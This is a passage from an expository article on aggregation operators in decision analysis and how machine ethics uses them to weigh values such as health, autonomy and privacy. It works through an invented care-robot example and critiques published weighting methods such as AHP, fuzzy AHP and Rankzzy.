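# Aggregation operators in decision analysis and their use in machine ethics

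## What an aggregation operator does, and what machine ethics needs it for

An aggregation operator is a mathematical function that combines several numbers into one that represents them all. Examples include the arithmetic mean, the minimum, the maximum and the median. Statisticians, economists and engineers all use such functions. In decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options that each have merits and drawbacks, an aggregation operator combines the separate evaluations of an option into an overall one, so that the option can be compared with others. Machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways, involves the same task whenever a machine's choice raises more than one moral consideration. For example, a robot that looks after a sick person may have to weigh the person's health against their privacy, and its program needs a formula for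 doing so.

### Options, criteria and scores

A decision problem of this sort starts with a list of options, which are the actions open to the person or machine that must choose, and a list of criteria for evaluating them. Each option has a score on each criterion, here a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The scores form a table with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. If one option has the highest score in every column, the choice is clear without any theory. Usually no option does, so the table alone doesn't settle the choice.

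Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA* (the initials stand for multicriteria decision aid), approach the problem from the other end. They begin with a person's preferences between whole options and look for a function u such that the person finds option x at least as good as option y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). The classical way to build u has two layers:

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

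Here x₁ is what the option offers in the first respect, u₁ turns that into a score, and F is the aggregation operator. This split into layers requires weak separability, which means that when two options differ in only one respect, the person's preference between them does not depend on what the two have in common. Someone who dislikes being watched when well but welcomes it when ill violates this condition, and a privacy score that doesn't depend on health will misrepresent that person's preferences.

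### The definition, and some operators that satisfy it

For n criteria, an aggregation operator is a function A that takes n scores between 0 and 1, returns a number between 0 and 1, and meets two requirements. First, it never decreases when a score increases: if xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every criterion i, then A(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ A(y₁, …, yₙ). Second, A(0, …, 0) = 0 and A(1, …, 1) = 1. Researchers in the field commonly accept both requirements, according to *Aggregation functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, 2011). The reasoning is that a representative value should increase, or at worst stay the same, when the values it represents increase, and should lie on the same scale as the inputs.

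These are weak demands. A function that returns 1 when every score is 1, and 0 in all other cases, meets them. So does a function that returns the first score and ignores the rest. Three operators with a better claim to attention are the weighted mean, the minimum and the maximum:

- Weighted mean: A(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight is negative and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1
- Minimum: A(x₁, …, xₙ) = the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ
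- Maximum: A(x₁, …, xₙ) = the largest of x₁, …, xₙ

When every weight equals 1/n, the weighted mean is the ordinary arithmetic mean. Grabisch and Labreuche call weighted sums the most classical choice for combining criteria.

Theorists sort this very large class by further properties, which a designer may or may not want:

- Idempotence: if all the scores are the same number, the result is that number.
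- Symmetry: exchanging scores between criteria leaves the result unchanged.
- Continuity: a small enough change in the scores never makes the result jump.

The product of the scores is an aggregation operator but not an idempotent one, since three scores of 0.5 multiply to 0.125. Whether that matters depends on what the result is for. Most people would want an option that is middling in every respect to get a middling overall score, and Grabisch and colleagues report that specialists in multicriteria decisions commonly accept idempotence for this reason. They also point out that idempotence relies on a score of 0.5 meaning the same thing on every criterion.

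Symmetry suits criteria of equal importance, so a weighted mean with unequal weights rightly lacks it. Continuity is useful because it keeps small measurement errors from changing the result much. The nilpotent minimum, which is not continuous, returns the smaller of two scores if they add up to more than 1, and otherwise returns 0. Scores of 0.5 and 0.51 give 0.5, but lowering the second score by 0.01 changes the result to 0.

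The result of an idempotent aggregation operator always lies between the worst score and the best. If the smallest score is m and the largest is M, replacing every score by m cannot raise the result, and replacing every score by M cannot lower it, because the result never falls when a score rises. By idempotence, these replacements give exactly m and M, so the original result lies between them.

### Where the theory came from

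The study of aggregation operators has three main sources. The oldest is the study of means, which Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, traces to the ancient Greeks. He credits Cauchy with probably the first modern definition, in 1821, of a mean as a function whose value lies between the smallest and the largest of its inputs. Chisini later defined a mean of several numbers as the one number that could replace each of them without changing some quantity of interest, such as their sum or product. De Finetti objected in 1931 that such a number need not lie between the smallest and the largest. In 1930, Kolmogorov and Nagumo listed properties that a mean ought to have and worked out which functions have them all, an axiomatic approach that much of the field has followed since. The second source is multi-attribute value theory, which supplied the two-layer formula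 above and the conditions under which a person's preferences allow it. The third is fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh founded in 1965. It allows a thing to belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1, so its users needed versions of "and" and "or" that work on degrees, and the simplest candidates are the minimum and the maximum. Gągolewski dates the formal study of all these functions together, as ways of summarising lists of numbers, to the 1980s. The results long remained scattered across many disciplines. Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, in *Monograph*, considered this more of a hindrance than a help, and they wrote their book *Aggregation Functions* to bring the results together.

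### Why designers of ethical machines meet the problem

Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, set the field's aim as ensuring that machines treat their human users, and perhaps other machines, in an ethically acceptable way. Researchers have since built many systems. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 systems in enough detail to classify them. Researchers usually build these systems because machines are taking over work in which people exercise moral judgement, such as driving, assessing loans and practising medicine. Some also hope that trying to program an ethical theory will expose what is unclear in it.

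Some machines have moral effects without needing to combine anything. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit agent. It handles money honestly because its programmers made it accurate, but nothing in its software represents honesty. An explicit agent represents moral principles or values and computes with them. A cash machine's programmers can settle any conflict between values before the machine exists, but an explicit agent has to settle conflicts as it meets them, in situations its designers may not have foreseen, so the designers must specify a general rule for doing so.

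How much a machine needs aggregation depends on where its ethics comes from. Zhong and colleagues list systems based on Kant's categorical imperative, utilitarianism, the laws of war, traffic codes, expert opinion and public surveys. A designer who applies one rule without exception has little to combine. But many designers start from several prima facie duties, each of which binds only if no weightier duty conflicts with it, and most of their work is then weighing these duties against each other. Anderson and Anderson built a robot of this kind and described it in Scientific American. It uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine, weighing the good the medicine would do, the harm that might come from missing it, and respect for the patient's autonomy. A program derived the principle from example cases in which the right answer was agreed.

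Some researchers hold that a machine should not act where people disagree about how to weigh such things. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that declining to act is also a decision with moral consequences, and that it gives up whatever good the machine could have done. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out inaction. Doing nothing is one more row in the table of scores, with its own scores for health, autonomy and the rest, and it may or may not rank first.

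### Values, people and theories

A machine may have to combine scores on several values, the judgements of several people, or the verdicts of several moral theories. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

Their example of combining values is a program that moderates a social media site and must decide whether to censor a post of the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Censoring it does well on protecting children from exposure but badly on preserving the historical record. Leaving it up does badly on exposure but well on both the historical record and public access to material in the public domain. If the program counts favourable marks, leaving it up wins by two to one. If instead a single decisive consideration settles the verdict on each option, censoring gets a negative verdict because of the loss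 to history, and leaving the picture up gets one because of the child's exposure, so neither wins.

People's judgements often come as rankings rather than scores. If a patient, a relative and a nurse each rank the options, the machine needs a voting rule, which is a function from their rankings to one or more chosen options. The same problem arises in much work on aligning AI systems with human preferences, though it often goes unstated. A developer who trains one model on feedback from many people is combining their judgements, even if no one chose the method.

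Moral theories can also conflict. A utilitarian theory may favour whatever does the patient most good, while a theory built on rights may forbid it without the patient's consent. A designer who is unsure which theory is correct can assign each a credence, the probability that it is correct, and combine their evaluations of an option, weighted by credence. Baum and Slavkovik treat this together with uncertainty about facts, such as whether the patient forgot the medicine or refused it. The mathematics can be the same, but the robot can find out whether the patient forgot by asking, and there is no comparable way to find out whether utilitarianism is true.

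A property that is reasonable for combining one kind of input may be unreasonable for another. Symmetry is natural for voters, since in most settings their rankings should not count for more because of who they are. It is much less natural for values, since few people think that privacy and survival matter equally, and for theories it makes sense only if the designer finds them equally credible. In practice, one task can involve several kinds of input. A hospital that asks ten people to weight three values has to combine both the people's judgements and the values. Baum and Slavkovik argue that people's judgements cannot replace moral reasoning about values, because someone must still decide whose judgements count and by what rule.

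### A care robot with three options

The following case and its numbers are invented. A robot cares for a patient at home who has skipped a dose of medicine. It can monitor the patient and send the readings to a nurse, call the doctor now, or remind the patient again in an hour. Its designers have scored these options on health, autonomy and privacy. Monitoring leaves the patient free to decide about the medicine but sends the nurse a stream of intimate data. Calling the doctor is safest for the patient's health but is done without the patient's consent. A reminder scores moderately on all three.

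| Option | Health | Autonomy | Privacy | Equal-weight mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Call | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Remind | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The robot monitors the patient under the equal-weight mean, reminds the patient again under the minimum, and calls the doctor under the maximum. The patient, the options and the scores are the same each time, so the choice of operator determines what the robot does.

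The definition of an aggregation operator does not help to choose between the three results. No operator can rank an option below another that it equals or beats on every criterion, but no option here does that, since Call is best for health, Monitor for autonomy and Remind for privacy. The further properties do not settle the choice either, because the equal-weight mean, the minimum and the maximum are all idempotent, symmetric and continuous. Idempotence does narrow the question a little, by fixing the result for Remind at 0.55 whatever the operator, but Monitor's can still fall anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and Call's anywhere from 0.3 to 1.0. We still have to decide how much Monitor's bad score for privacy should lower its result, and how much Call's poor scores for autonomy and privacy should lower Call's.

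A robot that used the maximum would call the doctor even if calling scored 0 for both autonomy and privacy, and it is hard to think of a moral view that would recommend this. The minimum and the mean are easier to defend, but the mean is a family of operators, one for each set of weights. If health has a weight of one half and the other two values have a quarter each, Monitor and Call tie at 0.675. If health has any more weight than that, and the other two weights remain equal, the robot calls the doctor.

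The choice can also change with the scores. The mean is continuous, so a small error in a score changes the total only slightly, but that can still reverse the order of two options whose totals are close. Under equal weights, Monitor leads Call by only 0.033. A nurse who gave Monitor's privacy a score of 0 instead of 0.1 would eliminate that lead.

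## Making the scores comparable and setting the weights

The care robot could have used different scores and weights to represent the same judgments about the patient. So a designer needs to know how much information the scores carry, whether a point of privacy is comparable with a point of health, and what a weight measures.

### What kind of number a score is

Measurement theorists classify scales by which changes to the numbers leave the information in them intact:

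- Ordinal scale: only the order of the numbers carries information. A nurse who grades options as poor, fair or excellent can label the grades 1, 2, 3 or 1, 5, 20, because any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as any other.
- Interval scale: the relative sizes of differences carry information too. Replacing every score x by αx + β, with α greater than 0, changes nothing of substance. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a replacement of this kind.
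- Ratio scale: zero means that there is none of the quantity, so only multiplication by a positive number is harmless, as when kilograms become pounds.

A ranking of options is meaningful, in the technical sense, if it stays the same under every rescaling that the scale permits. Otherwise, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

An interval scale allows designers to add a constant to every score, but doing so can change how the geometric mean ranks the options. For two scores, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so (0.4, 0.4) gets 0.4 and (0.9, 0.1) gets 0.3, and the balanced option ranks first. If the designers add 1 to every score, the geometric means of (1.4, 1.4) and (1.9, 1.1) are 1.4 and about 1.446, and the unbalanced option ranks first. This can't happen on a ratio scale, because multiplying every score by α also multiplies every geometric mean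 by α. Scoring from 0 to 1 doesn't make the scale a ratio scale if 0 is only a label for the worst level anyone considered. In that case 0 doesn't mean an absence of health or privacy, and the designers could have put it elsewhere.

The arithmetic mean preserves the ranking of options on an interval scale, since replacing every x by αx + β, with α > 0, turns a mean of m into αm + β. On an ordinal scale, relabeling the grades can change the ranking. If three grades are labeled 1, 2 and 4, an option with grades (1, 4) has a mean of 2.5 and beats one with grades (2, 2), whose mean is 2. If the grades are relabeled 1, 3 and 4, which keeps their order, the second option becomes (3, 3) and its mean of 3 beats 2.5. The minimum ranks the second option higher under both labelings, because it depends only on the order of the grades.

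So if the care robot's scores are only grades written as decimals, Monitor's higher mean is meaningless. To average the scores, the designers need evidence about the differences between them. Labreuche and Grabisch (2018), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, describe a technique for obtaining it, called Macbeth. An interviewer picks one criterion, holds all the others at their worst level, and asks a person to compare steps along the chosen one. For example, the interviewer might ask whether the gain in health from a missed dose to a late dose is twice as large as the gain from a late dose to a punctual one. The answers must be consistent. If the first step is twice the second, and the second is three times a third, the first must be six times the third. Once the interviewer has fixed which levels score 0 and 1, consistent answers determine the other scores.

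### Comparing one value with another

Even if health and privacy are each scored on a good scale, the scores may not be comparable with each other. How comparable they must be depends on the operator. Suppose the designers add 0.5 to the privacy scores only, so that privacy runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Every option's mean rises by the same amount, so the ranking by mean does not change. But the minimum now ranks Monitor first instead of Remind, because Monitor's lowest score has risen from 0.1 to 0.6. The minimum therefore requires comparable levels, meaning that a 0.3 on privacy must be as bad as a 0.3 on autonomy. The mean requires only comparable units, that is, a rate at which a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. If the designers double all the privacy scores, Call overtakes Monitor in the ranking by mean, but halving the weight on privacy restores the original order.

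People find it hard to compare levels on different criteria directly. Labreuche and Grabisch give the example of asking a car buyer whether a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres is better than a top speed of 200 kilometres an hour, a question that makes no sense to most buyers. They therefore ask for such comparisons at only two levels of each criterion, one that the person finds completely unacceptable and one that the person finds perfectly satisfactory. They score the first 0 and the second 1 on every criterion, and use the questions about steps to set the scores in between. This works if "completely unacceptable" means the same for privacy as for health, which a designer can doubt when the unacceptable level is an embarrassing leak for privacy and death for health.

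Some philosophers think that certain values have no common scale, so the difficulty is not only one of measurement. One argument for this supposes that a nurse, after careful thought, finds neither Monitor nor Call better than the other. Deleting the readings a day sooner would make Monitor slightly better. If the two options had been equally good, the improved Monitor would have to be better than Call. But the nurse may still find neither better, and this doesn't seem irrational. So the original options were not equal, and neither was better. Real numbers can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Joseph Raz took this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. He also argued that some values partly consist in a refusal to trade. On this view, someone who would name a price for a friendship has misunderstood what friendship is.

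One reply is that the nurse may be unsure of the exact exchange rate between privacy and health. Even if a precise rate exists, an improvement smaller than that uncertainty would not settle the choice. John Broome argues that many such cases involve vagueness, because "better than", like "bald", has no sharp boundary. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but she denies that they are incomparable. She says they are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Extreme cases support her claim that such values can be compared. Sending a nurse one reading to save a patient's life is clearly better than withholding it for privacy and letting the patient die, which would be hard to explain if health and privacy had nothing in common.

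A more practical reply is that the robot must act, and any action implies some rate of exchange between values. Its behaviour does imply a rate, but this doesn't show that the rate is correct or that only one rate is defensible. The argument from small improvements seems to me strong against giving each value a single exact weight, but weak against using a range of weights. Suppose one option counts as better than another only if it scores higher under every weight in the range. Then it is possible that neither of two options is better than the other, and that this remains so after a small improvement to one of them.

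Designers can also avoid scores by ranking the options on each value and combining the rankings, as Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023) do in *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*. Their stated reason is less philosophical than Raz's. They say that putting numbers on moral goodness can bring arbitrary quantities into a decision and lead to counterintuitive results. They arrange the values in a tree. In their example, a job site must choose among three recommender systems based on privacy, fairness and performance. Privacy branches into how many categories of data a system uses, how sensitive they are, and how large and complex the processing is. Fairness branches into fairness to users and fairness to the items recommended. The program ranks the systems on the criteria at the ends of the branches, where there are facts to compare, and combines those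 rankings up the tree.

When values are equally important, Taheri and colleagues treat each as a voter and use Copeland's rule, which gives an option one point for each rival it beats on more values than it loses on, and half a point for each draw. When some values take priority, the program is meant to use the others only to break ties. The first system won or tied for first under all four orders of priority they tried. The published results contain mistakes, though. When fairness and privacy share top priority, the first and third systems tie, but the first should win under Copeland's rule because it is ahead on fairness and level on privacy. When fairness alone has top priority, the second and third systems remain tied, although the third does better on privacy, which comes next.

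Using rankings avoids false precision but discards information the decision may need. On the care robot's scores, Call beats Monitor on health and privacy, Monitor beats Remind on health and autonomy, and Remind beats Call on autonomy and privacy. Each option has one win and one loss, so Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie. The tie would remain even if Monitor's privacy score were 0.39 instead of 0.1, just below Call's, because the size of a gap doesn't affect a ranking.

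### How a useless option can decide the outcome

Designers who do use numbers often start from quantities in different units, such as minutes of delay and megabytes of personal data. A common way to put them on one scale is min-max normalisation, which gives 0 to the worst option on each criterion, 1 to the best, and places the rest in proportion:

normalised score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

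However, the lowest and highest values depend on which options are on the list. Suppose option A has raw scores of (100, 40) and option B has (60, 70), and the two criteria have equal weights. A third option is worse than both A and B on both criteria, so there is no reason to choose it.

| Third option | A after normalising | B after normalising | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0.571) | (0.6, 1) | 0.786 | 0.800 |
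| (50, 0) | (1, 0.571) | (0.2, 1) | 0.786 | 0.600 |

B wins in the first case and A in the second, although nothing about A or B has changed. A leads B by 40 points on the first criterion, which is 0.4 of the range when the worst score is 0 and 0.8 when it is 50. This means the useless option has in effect doubled the weight on that criterion.

The care robot's ranking reverses in the same way. If its designers normalise the three columns with all the options included, Monitor has a mean of 0.593 and Call 0.556. If they first delete Remind, which ranks last, each column contains only a 0 and a 1, and the means become 0.667 for Call and 0.333 for Monitor. A robot built this way might monitor a patient when it can give a reminder but call the doctor when its speaker is broken, even though it would never have chosen the reminder.

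Timonin (2018), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, objects to the common practice of treating numerical data as comparable after a simple normalisation, writing that such approaches "clearly lack scientific rigour". The reference levels that Labreuche and Grabisch use avoid this problem, because the level a person finds unacceptable stays the same when an option is added or removed. Setting these levels takes more work than reading the highest and lowest numbers off a table, which is probably why so many designers normalise instead.

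### Swing weighting

Even with good scores, it makes little sense to ask someone how important privacy is compared with health without saying how much of each is at stake. Many people would accept a mild headache to keep their medical history private, but few would give up a day of life to hide their shoe size.

Swing weighting builds the stakes into the question. The interviewer proceeds as follows:

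1. Describe the 0 level and the 1 level of each criterion concretely.
2. Ask the person to imagine an option at the 0 level on everything.
3. Ask which single criterion they would most like to raise from 0 to 1, and give that swing 100 points.
4. Ask how many points each of the other swings deserves by comparison.
5. Divide each number by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a patient gives 100 points to the swing in health, 60 to autonomy and 40 to privacy. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Monitor scores 0.71, Call 0.67 and Remind 0.55, so the robot chooses Monitor.

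Suppose the designers redefine the health scale so that its 0 is the old 0.55, the lowest health score in the table. Monitor's health score becomes 0.778, Call's stays at 1 and Remind's falls to 0. If they keep the weight of 0.5 because "health is half of what matters", Call wins by 0.67 to 0.649. But the swing in health is now only 0.45 times as large as before, so it should get 45 points instead of 100. With 45, 60 and 40 points, the weights are about 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28, and Monitor wins again, by 0.60 to 0.54. The patient's values are the same throughout. A weight measures the value of moving between two particular levels, so it must be reset when those levels change. Call won only because the designers treated the weight as a measure of health's general importance and left it at 0.5.

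The Macbeth technique defines weights similarly. Labreuche and Grabisch explain that a criterion's weight is proportional to the gain in satisfaction when moving from an option that is unacceptable on every criterion to one that is perfect on that criterion and unacceptable on the rest. They extend the questions to options that are perfect on several criteria at once, which produces weights for sets of criteria. The weakness of all these questions is that they involve strange options. An option with perfect privacy and an unacceptable result for health might be a patient left to die undisturbed, and judgements about the value of privacy in that case may be a poor guide to ordinary ones.

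### Pairwise comparison and its fuzzy version

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from comparisons of two criteria at a time. An expert says how much more important one is than the other, in words that stand for numbers: 1 for equal importance, 3 for moderately more, 5 for strongly more, 7 for very strongly more and 9 for extremely more. The analyst enters each answer in a matrix and puts its reciprocal in the opposite cell, so if health scores 3 against autonomy, autonomy scores 1/3 against health.

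A care-robot study, *ff4ERA* (2025), provides an example. Its robot faces a patient who refuses a medicine, and its designers compare three ethical risks, which are physical harm, violation of autonomy and loss of trust. For simplicity they assume a single expert, whose judgements are as follows:

| | Harm | Autonomy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Trust | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

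One way to get weights is to take the geometric mean of each row and divide it by the sum of these means. The means are 2.47, 1 and 0.41, so the weights are about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

The judgements are not perfectly consistent. The expert judged harm three times as important as autonomy and autonomy three times as important as trust, which implies that harm is nine times as important as trust, but the expert said five. Saaty's check measures the size of such discrepancies. The analyst multiplies the matrix by the column of weights, divides each result by the corresponding weight, and averages. For a perfectly consistent matrix of n criteria, the average, λ, is n, and for an inconsistent one it is larger. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index of random matrices of the same size, which is 0.58 for three criteria. By convention,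 a ratio below 0.10 is acceptable. Here λ is about 3.04, the index is about 0.019 and the ratio is about 0.03, well below the limit.

The fuzzy version in *ff4ERA* replaces each number with a triangle of three numbers (lower, middle and upper) to allow for imprecise judgements. "Moderately more important" becomes (2, 3, 4) and "strongly more important" becomes (4, 5, 6). The analyst does the same calculation with the lower, middle and upper numbers to get three weights for each criterion, then averages these into a single weight and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Done correctly, the fuzzy calculation in this example gives about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, almost the same as the plain calculation, but it takes more work.

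The published weights are instead 0.573, 0.282 and 0.145, with a consistency ratio of 0.69. The paper acknowledges that this ratio is far above the limit and that the judgements may need revision, but still uses the weights. The judgements don't need revision, because the problem is in the arithmetic. The middle number for autonomy, for instance, should be the cube root of 1/3 × 1 × 3, which is 1, but the paper gives 1.15. A later simulation in the paper adds random noise to the same matrix 500 times. In the five sample results listed, the weight for harm is between 0.63 and 0.66, in line with the correct figure.

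Correcting the error reverses the order of autonomy and trust, but physical harm still ranks first. *ff4ERA* scores each risk by multiplying its weight by a risk level and a certainty factor. Fuzzy rules calculate the risk level from inputs such as blood pressure and the clarity of the patient's refusal. The certainty factor expresses confidence in those inputs and rules. The risk levels are 78 for harm, 25 for autonomy and 65 for trust, and the certainty factors are 0.632, 0.648 and 0.525. The published scores are 28.25 for harm, 4.57 for autonomy and 4.95 for trust. With the corrected weights, they are about 31.4, 4.2 and 3.6.

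Another problem is that the formula multiplies the risk to autonomy by a certainty factor that measures confidence that the violation of autonomy is low. The score for that risk therefore rises as the robot becomes surer that it is hardly violating the patient's autonomy. In the same paper's sensitivity analysis of the score for physical harm, the expert's weight and the certainty factor each explained more of the variation on its own than any single reading of the patient's condition. That result depends on the ranges the analysis used for the inputs, but it suggests that mistakes in the numbers experts supply matter here.

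The relabelling objection also applies to AHP. The word "moderately" doesn't inherently mean "three times", and Timonin cites AHP as an example of assigning arbitrary numbers to categories. If "moderately" stood for 2 and "strongly" for 4, the same expert's answers would be consistent, since 2 × 2 = 4. The weights would then be 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and loss of trust would again score higher than violation of autonomy. The expert also compares harm, autonomy and trust without being told how much of each is at stake, which is the problem swing weighting was meant to fix.

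When analysts use AHP to score the options as well as to weight the criteria, adding an option can change the order of the others, which is called rank reversal. Suppose a robot can call the doctor or give a spoken reminder, and health and autonomy have equal weight. Calling is 3 times as good as the reminder for health, and the reminder is 4 times as good as calling for autonomy. Standard AHP scales the scores on each criterion so that they add up to 1. Calling gets 0.75 for health and 0.2 for autonomy, a mean of 0.475, so the reminder wins with 0.525. Now add a written reminder that is exactly as good as the spoken one on both criteria. Calling gets 3/5 for health and 1/9 for autonomy, a mean of 0.356, while each reminder gets 1/5 and 4/9, a mean of 0.322, so the robot now calls the doctor.

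The two reminders share the points that one used to have, and they lose more on autonomy, where reminders do well, than on health. Dividing each score by the best score on that criterion, instead of by the total, prevents this because a copy cannot change the best score. A different new option still can, so only a scale whose reference points don't depend on the list of options gives full protection.

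### Learning weights from choices

Another approach is to ask people what they would choose and work backwards. Timonin describes how this works for a generalisation of the weighted mean, and the weighted mean itself is the simplest case. Each choice rules out some weights. If a nurse prefers Monitor to Call, the weights must satisfy

0.9h + 0.8a + 0.1p ≥ 1.0h + 0.3a + 0.4p

where h, a and p are the weights on health, autonomy and privacy. If the nurse also prefers Call to Remind, there is a second inequality of the same kind. The weights that satisfy both form a region, and the program can pick a point inside it or ask for more choices to make it smaller.

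Two choices do not narrow the weights much. In this example, the weight on health can still be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.83, and the weight on privacy anywhere from 0 to 0.40. With many choices from real people, usually no set of weights fits them all, so the program looks for the weights that make the total error smallest. A poor fit may mean that people chose carelessly, or that a weighted mean is the wrong operator for their values. More flexible operators fit more patterns but need more data, and Timonin warns that a very complex model learned from a few data points will not do well.

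This method avoids questions about importance, and people are used to making choices. But most of the work he reviews takes the scores as given and learns only the weights. If the scores for privacy are wrong, the program will adjust the weight on privacy to compensate, and the result will be unreliable for new options. Learned weights also reproduce any faults in the choices. If nurses routinely override elderly patients, a robot that learns from them will give autonomy a low weight, and the data alone can't show whether that weight is right. Anderson and Anderson's medicine robot avoided some of this by learning only from cases with an agreed right answer, though such cases help least with the disputes that weights are needed for.

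### Refusing to fix the weights

Every way of setting weights is partly arbitrary, so some researchers prefer not to choose a single set. *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) argues that fixed weights introduce the bias of whoever chose them. Its method, Rankzzy, takes a lower and an upper bound for each weight and calculates the range of scores an option can have within those bounds.

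The method first applies min-max normalisation to the scores, which are fuzzy numbers that represent the spread of opinions or measurements. For each option, it then searches the permitted weights for the lowest and highest overall scores. It computes these overall scores with a power mean, which can be set to behave like the weighted mean, the geometric mean, the minimum or the maximum. Next it converts the two fuzzy results to ordinary numbers by measuring their distance from zero. It combines these numbers using a parameter ν between 0 and 1, where 0 counts only the lowest score and 1 only the highest. Finally, it ranks the options by the result.

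A simple version of this, with ordinary numbers, the weighted mean and no normalisation, is easy to apply to the care robot. Each of the three weights can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, as long as they add up to 1.

| Option | Lowest score | Highest score | Midpoint (ν = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Call | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Remind | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The ranges show that Remind is a safe choice whose score doesn't depend on the weights, and that the other two could be much better or somewhat worse. The ranking is harder to defend. Call has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum than Monitor, so it beats Monitor for every ν, and the robot never monitors. It reminds the patient if ν is below about 0.32 and calls the doctor if ν is above that. Yet Monitor has the highest score under equal weights and under about 57 per cent of the permitted weightings,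 against 24 per cent for Call and 19 per cent for Remind.

This happens because each option's extremes come from different weights. Monitor scores 0.40 when privacy has a weight of 0.6, and Call scores 0.46 when autonomy has that weight. Comparing the two numbers therefore compares Monitor under weights that favor privacy with Call under weights that favor autonomy. A fairer comparison would apply the same weights to both options. Calculating the percentage of weightings that favor each option does that, but it adds the assumption that all weightings are equally plausible, which must also be defended.

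The method doesn't remove the judgement of stakeholders either. In the worked example of López-García and colleagues, a university chooses between multiple-choice and open-answer exams on fairness and cost. The stakeholders want fairness to matter most, so its weight is bounded between 0.6 and 1, and the weight of cost between 0.1 and 0.3. Someone also has to choose ν and the type of mean. Open-answer exams win, with 1.457 against 1.018. But the example treats higher cost as better. The multiple-choice exam takes about 2.5 to 3.6 hours of staff time and the open-answer exam about 0.8 to 1.5, yet the multiple-choice exam has the better cost score after normalisation. With this corrected, the open-answer exam is fairer and takes less staff time, so it would win under any weights and the example would no longer test the method.

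In 50 randomised experiments, Rankzzy took less than 5 seconds on average for problems with up to 23 values, and at most 34.19 seconds for 50 options and 40 values. López-García and colleagues also compared its rankings of random options with those of TOPSIS, an older technique that ranks options by their closeness to an ideal option and distance from the worst one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of options and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The median was above 0.745 for three of the four types of mean they tried. The method is therefore fast enough for many uses and usually resembles TOPSIS, but the results are no evidence that its rankings match anyone's moral judgement, since no person judged the random options. Because the method starts with min-max normalisation, a useless option can still change which of the others comes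 first.

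## Deciding how far a good score may offset a bad one

Even with comparable scores and well-chosen weights, a weighted mean can't express some ordinary judgements. Take two criteria and three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Someone may reasonably prefer the third, because each of the others fails completely on one criterion. If the first criterion has weight w, the weighted means are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so the third option can't rank first under any weights. It does rank first if each option is judged by its minimum score, since the minimums are 0, 0 and 0.4.

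The care robot example comes close to this. Some weights favour Remind when it scores 0.55 on everything, but none would if it scored 0.35, even though its worst score would still be higher than Monitor's (0.1) and Call's (0.3). This is because a mixture of one part Monitor and seven parts Call scores 0.9875 for health and 0.3625 for each of the other two values, so its weighted mean is above 0.35 under any weights. That mean lies between the weighted means of Monitor and Call, so at least one of them is also above 0.35.

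The weighted mean can be defended when a choice is repeated. A machine that faced the first choice every day could alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and average 0.5 on both criteria. If only long-run averages matter, this is better than always choosing the balanced option, which scores 0.4 on both. The defence doesn't hold if scoring 0 on a criterion for a single day matters in itself, as a day without any medical care would.

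Grabisch and Labreuche describe the same limit in terms of tolerance. Suppose two criteria are equally important. An intolerant person finds an option that is good on only one of them no better than an option that is bad on both. A tolerant person finds it as good as an option that is good on both. A weighted sum with equal weights scores the option halfway between these two extremes, so it can't represent either person. The weights represent only how important each criterion is, so the designers have to choose a different operator to express the degree of compensation.

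### Four classes of operator

*Aggregation Functions. Means* (Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, 2010) sorts operators into four classes by comparing each operator's result with the worst and best scores. In the table, P is the product of the three scores and Q is the product of their shortfalls from 1. For Monitor, P = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 and Q = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9.

| Class | Where the result lies | Example | Monitor | Call | Remind |
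|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Never above the worst score | Product, P | 0.072 | 0.12 | 0.166 |
| Disjunctive | Never below the best score | Probabilistic sum, 1 − Q | 0.982 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Averaging | Between the worst and the best | Arithmetic mean | 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.55 |
| Mixed | None of these for all scores | Uninorm, P/(P + Q) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.646 |

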